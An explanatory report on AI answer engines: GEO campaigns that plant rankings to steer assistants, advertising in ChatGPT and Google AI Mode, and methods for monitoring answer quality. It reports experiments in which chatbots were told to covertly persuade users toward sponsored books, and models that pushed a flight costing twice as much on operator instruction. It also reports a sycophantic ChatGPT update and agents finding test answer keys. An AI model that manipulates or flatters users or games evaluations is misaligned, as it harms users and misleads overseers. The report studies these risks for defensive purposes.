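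Established brands are harder to displace. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports that AI answer engines disproportionately recommend market leaders, and do so equally whether web search is on or off. A planted page about headphones therefore competes with other pages and with what the model learned about Sony and Bose in training. The bias weakened when the researchers described a particular buyer and budget. This bias offers some protection against invented brands, but it also puts good small brands at a disadvantage.

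### What engines have done about it

On 15 May 2026, Google added attempts to influence its AI answers to its spam policy, as a clarification of existing rules (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, 2026). In October, it extended its guidelines to a new category of spam in user-generated content (Montti, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, 2026). The same month, Google's John Mueller said its systems would eventually catch tactics such as promotional lists (Schwartz, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, 2026), which suggests that some of these tactics still work.

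The best evidence of an effect comes from Lily Ray, an SEO consultant. She examined Google's AI answers to 100 queries about business software and looked for citations of pages where a company ranked its own product first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Google left that company out of its recommendations in 83% of the answers that cited such a page. Publishing such a list could therefore mainly help the rivals it names.

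There is no earlier figure to compare with the 83%, so it may reflect a model's usual caution about self-praise rather than a new filter. The 38% fall in citations is better evidence that something changed, though it doesn't show what Google did to cause it. Ray works with companies that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

Marketers in the Chinese network adapted quickly. In March 2026 a national television programme exposed a GEO service that had made major assistants recommend a fictitious product. Tang and colleagues found that the share of promotions with ranking titles on the main Bilibili accounts fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. But the number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall. That September the bicycle maker's campaign switched almost entirely to other formats, mainly articles that criticised misleading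 rankings and then gave the company's "real" position.

A filter for ranked lists would miss those articles. Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the accounts instead, and treating near-identical articles from one network as a single source. They did not test this on an engine. A strict filter could also exclude a small manufacturer that honestly describes its own product, because it can look much like a spammer.

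### From fewer clicks to fewer pages

AI answers could also make the web worse without any manipulation, by taking away the visitors whose traffic funds good pages. The evidence for lost traffic is strong: in a randomised experiment, AI Overviews cut clicks on organic results by 39.8%. The effects on revenue and page quality are inferred. In a summary published by the Indian School of Business, Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* warns that publishers' revenue "may simply disappear", but the experiment measured neither revenue nor what publishers produced.

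Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headphone review site gets 10,000 visits a month. Google sends 6,000 of them, half from searches that now show an AI Overview. If those 3,000 visits fall by 40%, the site loses 1,200 visits, or 12% of its total. If it used to keep 10% of its income as profit, it would now lose money. It could test fewer headphones, charge readers, find visitors elsewhere or close, and each choice would affect AI answers differently.

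*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) sets out a mathematical model of how this could get worse. In the model, good publishers have other ways to earn money, such as subscriptions, so they are the first to block AI companies, and the average quality of the remaining pages falls. The paper cites evidence for parts of this process: AI Overviews reduced daily traffic to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%, and about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million.

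Those two rates would have only a modest effect by themselves. If 100 of every 1,000 review sites test carefully, and 25% of those sites and 10% of the others block crawlers, careful sites fall from 10% to 8.5% of the sites an engine can read. Popularity is also a poor measure of quality. The loss would be much larger if careful sites also stopped publishing, which the blocking figures don't measure.

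*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on output. It uses archived pages, traffic estimates and job advertisements to study news publishers from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. Publishers did not speed up their output of text, as they might have if they were mass-producing AI articles. They also did not cut back on editorial job postings, which rose as a share of all their postings. Their pages gained interactive features and advertising technology faster than retail sites' pages did.

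This is reassuring only about the early period, because search traffic to these publishers was stable until May 2024 and the study ends just as it began to fall. Newspapers also have subscribers and well-known names, which a small review site may lack. Job advertisements show that a publisher wanted to hire, but they don't show whether it published more or better work.

Zhao and Berman also cite research that found fewer contributions to online knowledge communities after people adopted generative AI. Volunteers on those sites don't depend on advertising, so lost revenue is an unlikely cause. People who ask a chatbot no longer post their questions on a forum, where someone might have written an answer for others to find.

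### Blocking, opt-outs and licences

About 75% of the largest news publishers that Zhao and Berman studied blocked AI crawlers, mostly from mid-2023. In the six weeks after blocking, their weekly visits fell by about 7% compared with publishers that had not blocked the crawlers. A separate panel of human visitors showed a similar but less certain fall, so the loss of bot visits probably doesn't explain it. Some publishers later let the crawlers back in. A publisher that blocks crawlers can therefore lose readers while also removing its pages from the material that AI answers can use. A paywall that crawlers can't pass would also keep articles out of that material.

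Google poses a harder problem because publishers depend on its ordinary search results. In September 2025, the US court in the antitrust case declined to require Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI products. The judge noted he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) argues that the click experiment now supplies the missing evidence. Competition authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil and India are examining how Google's AI search affects publishers.

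Radsch, who directs a media centre at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, doubts that individual opt-outs would help much. If one headphone reviewer opts out, Google can still write the Overview from other reviews, and the reviewer loses even the few clicks the Overview's links brought. Publishers would have more power if they opted out together, but each does better by staying in while the others opt out.

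Licensing could replace some of the lost income. Radsch objects that the companies taking publishers' traffic also set the terms of payment, and that Google has the most power to do so because publishers can't realistically leave its index. Martinez describes a theoretical model in which citations and payments keep writers producing, but that result depends on the model's assumptions. The design of the payments would matter as much as their size. A fixed sum for a large newspaper's archive would do nothing for a small site that tests air purifiers, and a payment for each citation would give publishers of promotional lists another reason to produce them.

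## How advertising could change AI answers

The GEO vendor that charged $14 for 13 posts had to hope an answer engine would find them. The company that runs the engine can steer answers far more easily, because it trains the model, writes the model's instructions and controls which sources the model uses. Whether the company has a reason to do so depends on how it earns money.

### How the companies earn money in late 2026

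OpenAI built ChatGPT's business on subscriptions, but few users pay. Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, a reported 35 million, or about 4%, subscribed to the Plus or Pro plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ads for American users of the free plan and of Go, which cost $8 a month (Fortune, 2026). The ads began on 9 February, and the more expensive plans still have none. By October 2026, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

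Ads still bring OpenAI little money. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue in August at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about 5% of the company's total revenue in 2025, and roughly a dollar a year for each weekly user. In 2022, Google took in $1 billion from search and related services every two or three days.

Google sells ads in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google partly attributed the slowdown to AI Mode earning less. In October, Google began expanding AI Mode ads beyond the United States. Doctorow expects companies to start squeezing their users when growth slows, though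 Google's search revenue is still growing by 12% a year.

Microsoft has tested ads inside Copilot conversations since late 2025, according to The Keyword. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, which is separate from AI Mode. Anthropic said the next month that it would keep ads out of its assistant, Claude. Perplexity began testing ads in 2024 but dropped them around February 2026.

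Selling products inside the chat has gone badly so far. From November 2025, Walmart let people buy about 200,000 products without leaving ChatGPT. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that these shoppers completed purchases about a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's own site, and that Walmart ended the trial. OpenAI later gave up the checkout project, according to *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (EconoTimes, 2026).

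OpenAI has since tried another approach. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it announced a way for AI agents to pay with a user's card, at first only for American Pro subscribers. OpenAI initially takes no cut of these purchases, according to Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026). If it later charged a fee, it would have a direct interest in whether people buy, and possibly in which shop they use.

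### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI calls its main rule for ads "answer independence". *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter its answers. Ads are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI keeps them away from conversations about health or politics, and from accounts it believes belong to people under 18. US Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

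Google's rule is looser because it allows labeled ads inside the answer. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes a format called Highlighted Answers, which Google was testing in May. When AI Mode lists recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip, an ad labeled "Sponsored" can appear in the list. Google's Gemini model adds an explanation to the ad, which Google calls an "independent" explanation.

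That word is hard to accept without more evidence, since Google both sells the ad and supplies the model that explains it. In the same announcement, Google promised shopping ads in which Gemini would explain why the advertiser's product "may be the right choice". Text written to give reasons for buying an espresso machine is a sales pitch, even if every reason is true.

Companies can also change their rules. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, note that the industry had earlier described ads in chatbots as a "last resort". OpenAI has already changed how it chooses between ads. In February, it said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the most relevant ad would come first, but according to the help page, advertisers' bids now count too. This change affects only the ads, but outsiders should watch for small steps like it.

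### Four routes from money to an answer

Money could influence an answer about headphones in at least four ways, and they differ greatly in how much an outsider can see.

| Route | Example | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled ad beside the answer | A headphone ad below the recommendations | The ad, its label, its position and how often it appears |
| A sponsored item within the answer | A paid place in a list of five pairs | The item if it has a label; without one, only a pattern across many answers |
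| Sources or products chosen to favour partners | Links that go mostly to shops with a deal | Whether a shop appears more often after signing a deal than similar shops without one |
| Training that rewards engagement or purchases | A model that has learned to encourage upgrades | Differences in behaviour between versions of the model, but not their cause |

The main companies' published ad products use the first two routes. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, University of Michigan, 2026) argues that companies and academics have concentrated on the forms of advertising that are easiest to see. Nobody has good methods for detecting, measuring or disclosing the less visible forms.

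An ad beside the answer looks harmless if the system that chooses the ad really is separate from the one that writes the answer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), ChatGPT's ad software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers, uses them to find ads on similar subjects, and has a language model nominate candidates. The chat model can't see the chosen ad unless the user shares it.

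This design stops advertisers from buying a better answer, but the company can still notice that some kinds of answer earn more than others. An answer that recommends cleaning an old pair of headphones gives the ad system fewer products to match ads to than one that compares five new pairs. If OpenAI tested two versions of its model and the second brought in more ad revenue, executives could prefer it without any advertiser's involvement. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. But Google kept ads and search similarly separate in 2019, and its ads executives still pressed the search team for more queries.

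Favouring partners would be harder to detect, because an engine has to leave out some shops anyway. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, from November 2026, describes how companies can claim a profile, update their details and see how people engage with them. Accurate opening hours help everyone, but the risk is that ChatGPT might start recommending businesses with profiles more often than equally good ones without. Researchers could check by asking ChatGPT the same questions before and after a business joins. Walmart's trial offered a similar opportunity, because it had a clear start and end.

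Search has a precedent for this worry in the European Commission's July ruling that Google favours its own services.

### What happens when a chatbot tries to sell a book

Salvi and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on sponsored advice. They had 2,012 people who often read e-books choose a book from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

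| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

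People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column shows the average accuracy score. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and these people account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the chatbot that tried to persuade them reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

Chat alone made little difference, and the gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The large effect appeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade. The results are therefore a much stronger warning about sponsored advice inside an answer than about a separate ad below it. The comparison with search is also somewhat unfair, because the sponsored books on the search page had no sales pitch and real search ads usually do.

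The labels seemed to lower the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but within the margin of error, the effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to no fall. In Edelman and Gilchrist's experiment, a clearer label cut clicks on search ads by about a quarter. A label may have less effect when it appears beside a list of good reasons to buy.

Steering people toward sponsored books did not necessarily harm them, because the software picked those books at random and they were on average as good as the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and roughly a third kept it, with no clear difference between the versions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade and by about 1 point among those who had used the search page.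 Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it. A person has more to lose if a chatbot talks them into buying $300 headphones when a $40 pair would do.

People who used the chatbots also reported more satisfaction than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was designed to benefit a sponsor. OpenAI has said that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It has not published those measures, and they can't detect influence that people never noticed, because such influence wouldn't reduce their trust.

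### Sponsored flights at twice the price

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models, in which instructions from the chatbot's operator gently steered the model towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the tests on 12 models, ten of them open-source, running each test 100 times per model, and got similar results. It also tried four short messages that users could add to protect themselves. The most effective one asked for a table, which makes it easy to see that one product costs twice as much as another. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across the open-source models, and to zero on the two OpenAI models. But users have to suspect a problem before they try to fix it, and most of the people choosing books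 didn't suspect one.

In these laboratory tests, the researchers instructed the models to favour a sponsor. The results show that most of the tested models would follow such instructions if a company gave them, so users depend more on the company's rules than on the model to reject them. The tests can't show that ChatGPT or AI Mode is steering users towards sponsors today, and OpenAI says that advertisers have no such influence over ChatGPT.

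Other businesses can already give such instructions, because they can build chatbots on the same models. Google's May announcement included a chatbot inside an ad, which answers questions on the advertiser's behalf. For example, a student could ask a university's chatbot about its courses. Most students would expect a university to promote itself, so this seems fairly safe as long as they can easily tell whose chatbot it is.

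Ads may become less obvious as companies improve them. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compare two versions of an answer containing an ad. They judge which version reads more smoothly, with an ad that does not feel "abruptly inserted", and which ad is easier to notice. A company that rewarded smoothness alone could end up with ads that people don't recognise as ads. OpenAI has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually means that an ad looks like the content around it.

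### The case for ads

Ads fund the service for people who would otherwise get a worse one or none. If only about 4% of users buy a main subscription, someone else has to pay for the rest. OpenAI argues that ads let it offer free users more messages and better tools.

An economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) gives another reason to expect good free answers. A more capable assistant better understands what a user wants, which helps the company choose relevant ads. The company therefore earns more from free users when it serves them well. The model also includes an opposing effect, because people lose more when ads interfere with a good assistant than with a poor one.

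Ads can also tell people about new businesses, as they probably did on the anonymous search engine. This may matter even more for AI answers, which tend to recommend market leaders. A small headphone maker that barely appears in the model's training data could at least buy an ad below the answer.

Google's evidence that its AI features help shoppers is weaker than it sounds. The company says 75% of people make faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode, but the survey behind that figure covered only online shoppers who already used AI Mode or AI Overviews for shopping. It also did not test whether their decisions were better.

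People seem to care most about disclosure. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which more than a third of the comments about ads in AI answers mentioned trust and objectivity. The sample is small, and most people had not yet seen such an ad. Keeping ads clearly separate from the answer would address much of this concern. The book experiment gives less reason to think that labeling the chatbot's own recommendation would do so.

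### What subscriptions reward

A company can drift towards answers that please users even without ads. If it relies on subscriptions, it needs people to keep paying, and they may cancel an assistant that finds the flaw in their business plan and keep one that praises it. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users, and said the company had relied too much on their short-term feedback.

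Commercial pressure can affect small details of how an assistant talks. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) describes a field experiment at an American startup whose chatbot plans trips. The startup randomly assigned 282 users to a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic, one instructed to be neutral, or one given no instructions about tone. The enthusiastic version led users to write longer messages. Both the enthusiastic and neutral versions sold more subscriptions than the one with no instructions about tone.

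The neutral version also sold more, so enthusiasm can't be the whole explanation. Each version had fewer than 100 people on average, so the result needs repeating. The experiment did not measure flattery or the quality of the travel plans. But it took place in a working product, and it shows how easily a company can test which tone sells best. A company that trained its model on such results would be using the fourth route in the table to sell its own subscriptions.

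Subscriptions also make the quality of answers depend on what people pay. To sell a better plan, a company has to keep the free one noticeably worse, and *Monetizing Intelligence* treats this as the central problem for companies that sell both ads and subscriptions. ChatGPT's free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation and deep research. Two people who ask about the same medicine could therefore get answers of different quality because only one of them pays. Ordinary web search has never worked like that for most people, since Google gives everyone the same service whatever they can afford.

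Falling costs may narrow the gap between what free users and subscribers get. The price of running a model of a given ability has dropped sharply, so a company can afford to give free users what only subscribers had a year or two earlier. Some gap will remain as long as the best models are expensive to run.

### Fewer alternatives than a results page

Much of what happened in search should carry over to AI answers. An AI company under pressure to grow can put more ads on a page or make the ad labels fainter. Its users will rarely know what a better answer would have looked like, just as most Google users never compare its results with Bing's. Ads near an AI answer can also hold their value, since AI Overviews did not measurably change how often people clicked on ads.

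The biggest difference is how many alternatives to the sponsored item a person can see. Someone who distrusts the four ads above a list of headphone reviews can scroll past them to ten organic results. If an AI answer recommends three pairs and one company has paid for its place, two independent choices are left. If an agent with access to a payment card picks the headphones, the user may see only the pair awaiting approval.

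Readers can discount the wording of an ordinary search ad as a boast because the advertiser wrote it. But the same AI answer may explain both how noise cancelling works and why the sponsored headphones are a good choice. On the other hand, people can question an AI answer in ways they can't question a page of links, such as by asking for cheaper options, the drawbacks, or a table.

When Google shows poor search ads, people click on fewer of its ads later. An AI company that put poor recommendations into its answers could lose more, because people who learned to distrust the recommendations might also stop trusting the rest of the answer. The company therefore has a stronger reason for restraint than Google had, but only if people can tell that the recommendations are poor.

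## How to measure the quality of AI answers over time

No independent record shows how good Google's results were in the years when critics believe they got worse. Recording AI answers now can prevent the same gap. *The enshittification of online search?* noted that researchers lacked robust, affordable ways to track search quality. AI answers are harder to track than links because a company can change the model, the search system or the hidden instructions without telling anyone, and the same question can get different answers within hours.

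### What a comparison in 2023 got right and wrong

Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that passed an automatic test fell from 52% to 10%. Those models are long out of date, but the results still show how a measured decline can mislead.

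Half of the 1,000 numbers in the first task were prime. By June, GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and it called almost every number composite. Its 51% accuracy therefore depended heavily on the mix of numbers. It would have scored close to 100% on a test with only composite numbers and close to zero on one with only primes.

The programs failed because GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the automatic test could not run. With the marks removed, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The drop to 10% still affected any business that fed the code straight into other software. GPT-4 may have got better for people who copied code from a chat window, though with only 50 problems that rise could be chance.

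Chen and colleagues also took precautions that later monitors should copy. They ran the same version twice to see how often its answers changed. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when they reran a single version. They counted refusals separately, and found that GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion questions in March but only 22.1% in June. They also compared individual answers. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, but 12% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

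### Choosing the queries

A monitor should draw its queries from real use. People can donate their queries or install a browser extension that records their searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used queries donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Volunteers are not typical of all users, but their queries are closer to everyday use than queries that researchers make up.

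The next step is to remove personal details from the queries and divide them by type, such as product advice, health, news, recipes and local services. Each type needs its own score. Any overall average should keep each type's weight fixed over time, or it will change whenever the mix of queries changes.

Studies that sample different queries can get very different figures for how often AI Overviews appear. Agarwal and Sen found an Overview for about 42% of their participants' own queries in January and February 2026. Xu and colleagues found one for 13.7% of trending queries in March and April. Because the queries differed, these figures don't show that Google cut its use of Overviews by two-thirds in two months.

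The choice of queries is a likelier explanation. About half of the trending queries were about sports, and Overviews appeared for only 9.8% of those, compared with 46.1% of queries about hobbies and leisure. Wording made an even bigger difference. An Overview appeared for 64.7% of trending queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others, but only 7.6% of the trending queries were questions. If 59% had been questions, the same two rates would have produced an overall figure of 42%:

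0.59 × 64.7% + 0.41 × 9.5% ≈ 42%

Nobody has published the share of questions among the participants' queries, so this shows only that query choice could explain the whole gap. The browsers also differed, since Xu and colleagues used a fresh one in Virginia for each search and the participants used their own. Agarwal and Sen mention a third figure, 67%, from a team that used a curated list of queries, and attribute the difference from their own result to the queries.

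The results also depend on the day. On 2 April 2026, when the Artemis II mission launched, Overviews appeared for 32.1% of trending queries. Each round of measurement, or wave, should therefore last at least a couple of weeks.

### A fixed panel and a rotating one

Some of the queries should keep exactly the same wording in every wave. Without this fixed panel, nobody can tell whether a difference between waves comes from the answers or the questions. The public broadcasters' two rounds of news tests in 2025 had this problem.

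A fixed panel goes out of date, though. Few people in 2029 will ask about a headphone model from 2026. A monitor might therefore keep 1,000 fixed queries and add 500 new ones each quarter, chosen by the same method. Keeping each new query for two waves would allow some direct before-and-after comparisons among the rotating queries too.

Comparing the two parts also helps explain changes in scores. If scores rise on the fixed panel but not on comparable new queries, the engine has probably improved at the test but not in general. If scores fall only on the new queries, people may have started asking harder questions.

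### What to record with each answer

The monitor should save the full answer with the date and time, the model version, the user's location and the type of account. It should also save the cited pages and any other retrieved pages the engine discloses, and it has to do this immediately, before the pages change.

A company can update a model without changing its name, so the date of a test may be the only sign that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

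The monitor should also note whether it used the ordinary app or an API, a connection that lets software send questions directly to a model. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four companies' models through APIs. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to 14% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 83%. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, searched in response to 634 prompts when given its own instructions and 478 when given those written for GPT-5.3-chat. A company can therefore change how often an engine searches by editing its instructions, which users never see.

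In the donated app conversations, Grok and DeepSeek ran several searches at once, but through the APIs they ran one at a time. An API is cheaper and easier to automate, but monitoring only the API may miss changes in the app, which is what most people use.

Location has mattered less so far. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) ran 4,706 queries from the United States and Germany and found only minor differences. All the queries were in English, so the result may not apply to people who search in German. Google has since stopped applying some spam penalties to results in the EU, which is a good reason to keep recording location.

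Account type matters too, because a monitor that tested only a paid account could miss a decline that affected most users.

### Asking the same question again

Kirsten and colleagues asked Google whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. The AI Overview's answer was "no", which is correct, but five minutes later it was "yes".

They repeated many questions of this kind on five AI systems. Within five minutes, between 9% and 27% of the answers switched between yes, no and mixed, even with randomness set to its minimum on the systems that allow it. For AI Overviews, which have no such setting, the rates were 17% and 11% in two sets of runs. Some of these switches may be errors by the AI judge that classified the answers. Still, a monitor that ran each question once per wave would record many changed answers even if the company had changed nothing.

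Asking each question three times, at different hours, would let the monitor report both the average score and how often the three answers disagree, which is also a measure of quality. Three runs of one query can't replace three different queries, though, because the runs share a topic and often draw on the same pages.

### Sources change faster than answers

Kirsten and colleagues also ran their searches twice in 2025, about two months apart. For AI Overviews, only 18% of the links from the two rounds appeared in both, compared with 45% for organic results. Yet the range of topics the answers covered stayed about the same. A new set of sources is therefore weak evidence that the answers got better or worse.

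For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked models from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about American home internet services every day for 90 days in the summer of 2026. When they compared odd days with even days, only about 10% of the variation in how often pages were cited looked like day-to-day chance.

Comparing odd and even days makes citations seem more stable than they were. Both sets of days ran through the whole summer, so a page that an engine cited throughout July and never in September would get a similar count on each. The researchers also compared which pages on a website the engines cited most in different two-week periods. Periods ten weeks apart shared only 14% of this variation for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity. Someone who measures citations in one short wave a year could easily mistake this ordinary turnover for a trend.

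Perplexity's result means little, since its model cited nothing in 96% of answers. Chen and Koudas also used small, cheap models through APIs and questions written for one internet provider. They measured which sites were cited but did not test whether the answers were true, so their findings don't show whether users got better advice.

### Five separate scores

A single quality score can hide a decline in one area behind an improvement in another. The table lists five scores and how each could mislead on its own.

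| Score | What the judge decides | How it could mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether the answer was right on the day | A vague answer contains few errors |
| Claim support | Whether the cited pages back each claim | A marketing page can back a false claim |
| Source quality | Whether the cited sites are reliable | A reliable site may not contain the claim |
| Omissions | Which facts on a list written in advance are missing | A very long answer omits little but may bury the main point |
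| Refusals | Whether the engine answered at all | Refusing a dangerous request may be right |

Someone has to write the list of necessary facts before seeing the answers, as doctors did for the HealthBench questions.

Refusals can distort the other scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google shows Overviews for 60 easy queries, of which 3 are wrong, and 40 hard ones, of which 8 are wrong. The error rate is 11%. If Google then stops showing Overviews for half the hard queries, and the rest are as accurate as before, the error rate falls to 8.75% (7 of 80), even though no answer has improved. Users may still be better off without the withheld answers, so the monitor should report the share of queries answered, the error rate among answers, and the error rate on queries that got an answer in both waves.

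### How many answers a wave needs

Suppose the true share of unsupported claims rises from 11%, the rate in the audit by Xu and colleagues, to 13%. A monitor wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of independent claims it needs in each wave is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

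With p₁ = 0.11 and p₂ = 0.13, the result is about 4,100 claims. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Claims from the same answer are not independent, because one badly chosen page can spoil several of them. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for this kind of calculation, warns that treating related samples as independent understates the error. The usual correction multiplies the number by

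1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of claims per answer and r is the correlation between claims in the same answer. The Overviews in the audit averaged about 13 claims. If r is 0.1, which is an assumption, the multiplier is 2.2. The monitor then needs about 9,100 claims, or 700 answers.

| Rise to detect | Independent claims per wave | Claims per wave when r = 0.1 | Answers per wave |
|---|---|---|---|
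| 11% to 15% | 1,100 | 2,400 | 190 |
| 11% to 13% | 4,100 | 9,100 | 700 |
| 11% to 12% | 16,000 | 35,100 | 2,700 |

The number of answers needed depends heavily on r. If r were 0.3, detecting the two-point rise would take almost 1,500 answers, so a monitor should estimate r in a small trial first.

Collecting 700 Overviews takes about 1,700 queries if Overviews appear for 42% of queries, and about 5,100 if they appear for 13.7%. These numbers apply separately to each type of query in which the monitor should detect a two-point change.

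Using a fixed panel of queries can reduce the number of answers needed. If a query that produced many unsupported claims in one wave tends to do so in the next, comparing its results across waves removes some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the queries' results in the two waves, about 350 answers would be enough.

Tracking more scores produces more false alarms. A team that tracks five scores for each of five types of query makes 25 comparisons per wave. At the 5% significance level, it should expect more than one false alarm per wave even if nothing has changed, so it should choose its main measure in advance. Constant checking makes the problem worse. When Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, reran a common rolling test with each new score, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of scores in which nothing had changed.

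### When the right answer changes

A correct answer can become false when the facts change. In September 2025, Kirsten and colleagues ran a trending query about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death. A version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search the web answered that he was alive, which had been true a few weeks earlier.

Each question therefore needs a dated answer key. Answers about capital cities need only an occasional check, while those about prices, office holders and product recommendations need a new key in every wave. The monitor should report scores for stable and fast-changing questions separately, because a model that relies on its training could keep a perfect score on capitals while giving increasingly outdated advice about headphones.

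### Leaked questions and companies that tune to the panel

If the monitor publishes its questions and answers, they may end up in a model's training data. An answer engine can also find them online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this problem. The search results may reveal the test's name, or the engine may find the article the testers used to write the question. At worst, it finds the question with its answer.

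A good answer engine should often find the original article, so a monitor shouldn't count that as cheating. But if the engine finds the answer key, the result is worthless. The monitor can check for this by searching the saved pages for the wording of its own questions.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) lists two common remedies, continually collecting new questions and transforming old ones. Rewording questions is risky for the fixed panel. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) cites research in which small changes to a query altered the sources, so an answer might change just because the question was reworded. It is safer to keep the fixed panel private and publish its questions only after retiring them.

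Keeping the test questions secret doesn't fully prevent a company from tuning its answers to them, because the company receives every query. If the same questions arrive every morning from the same data centre, the company could easily recognise them and improve only those answers. To make the test harder to recognise, the monitor can spread its queries over the day and ask volunteers to submit some from their own accounts. If the volunteers get worse answers than the automated system, the company may be treating the test differently, though the volunteers' accounts and search histories could also explain the gap.

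### When the judge changes

Large monitoring projects need AI judges because few can afford to have people check 9,100 claims in every wave, but companies replace the models used as judges too. Suppose a new version of the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the supported claims that the old version accepted. The measured share of unsupported claims would rise from 11% to about 12.8% even if the answers had not changed. That increase is almost as large as the change the sample was designed to detect, and a larger sample would make it look more certain without correcting the error.

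In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested how replacing a judge model with a newer version changes its scores, using the same machine-learning research proposals and three AI models. The newer Qwen model scored the proposals more leniently, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of them the same score, although it still wrote a specific critique of each. The newer Gemma model was harsher on a set of specially constructed examples, but on a broader pool the difference was small enough to be chance. A newer judge is not reliably stricter, and a test on unusual examples can exaggerate the change. The size of these shifts may be different for judges that check claims against pages rather than score proposals.

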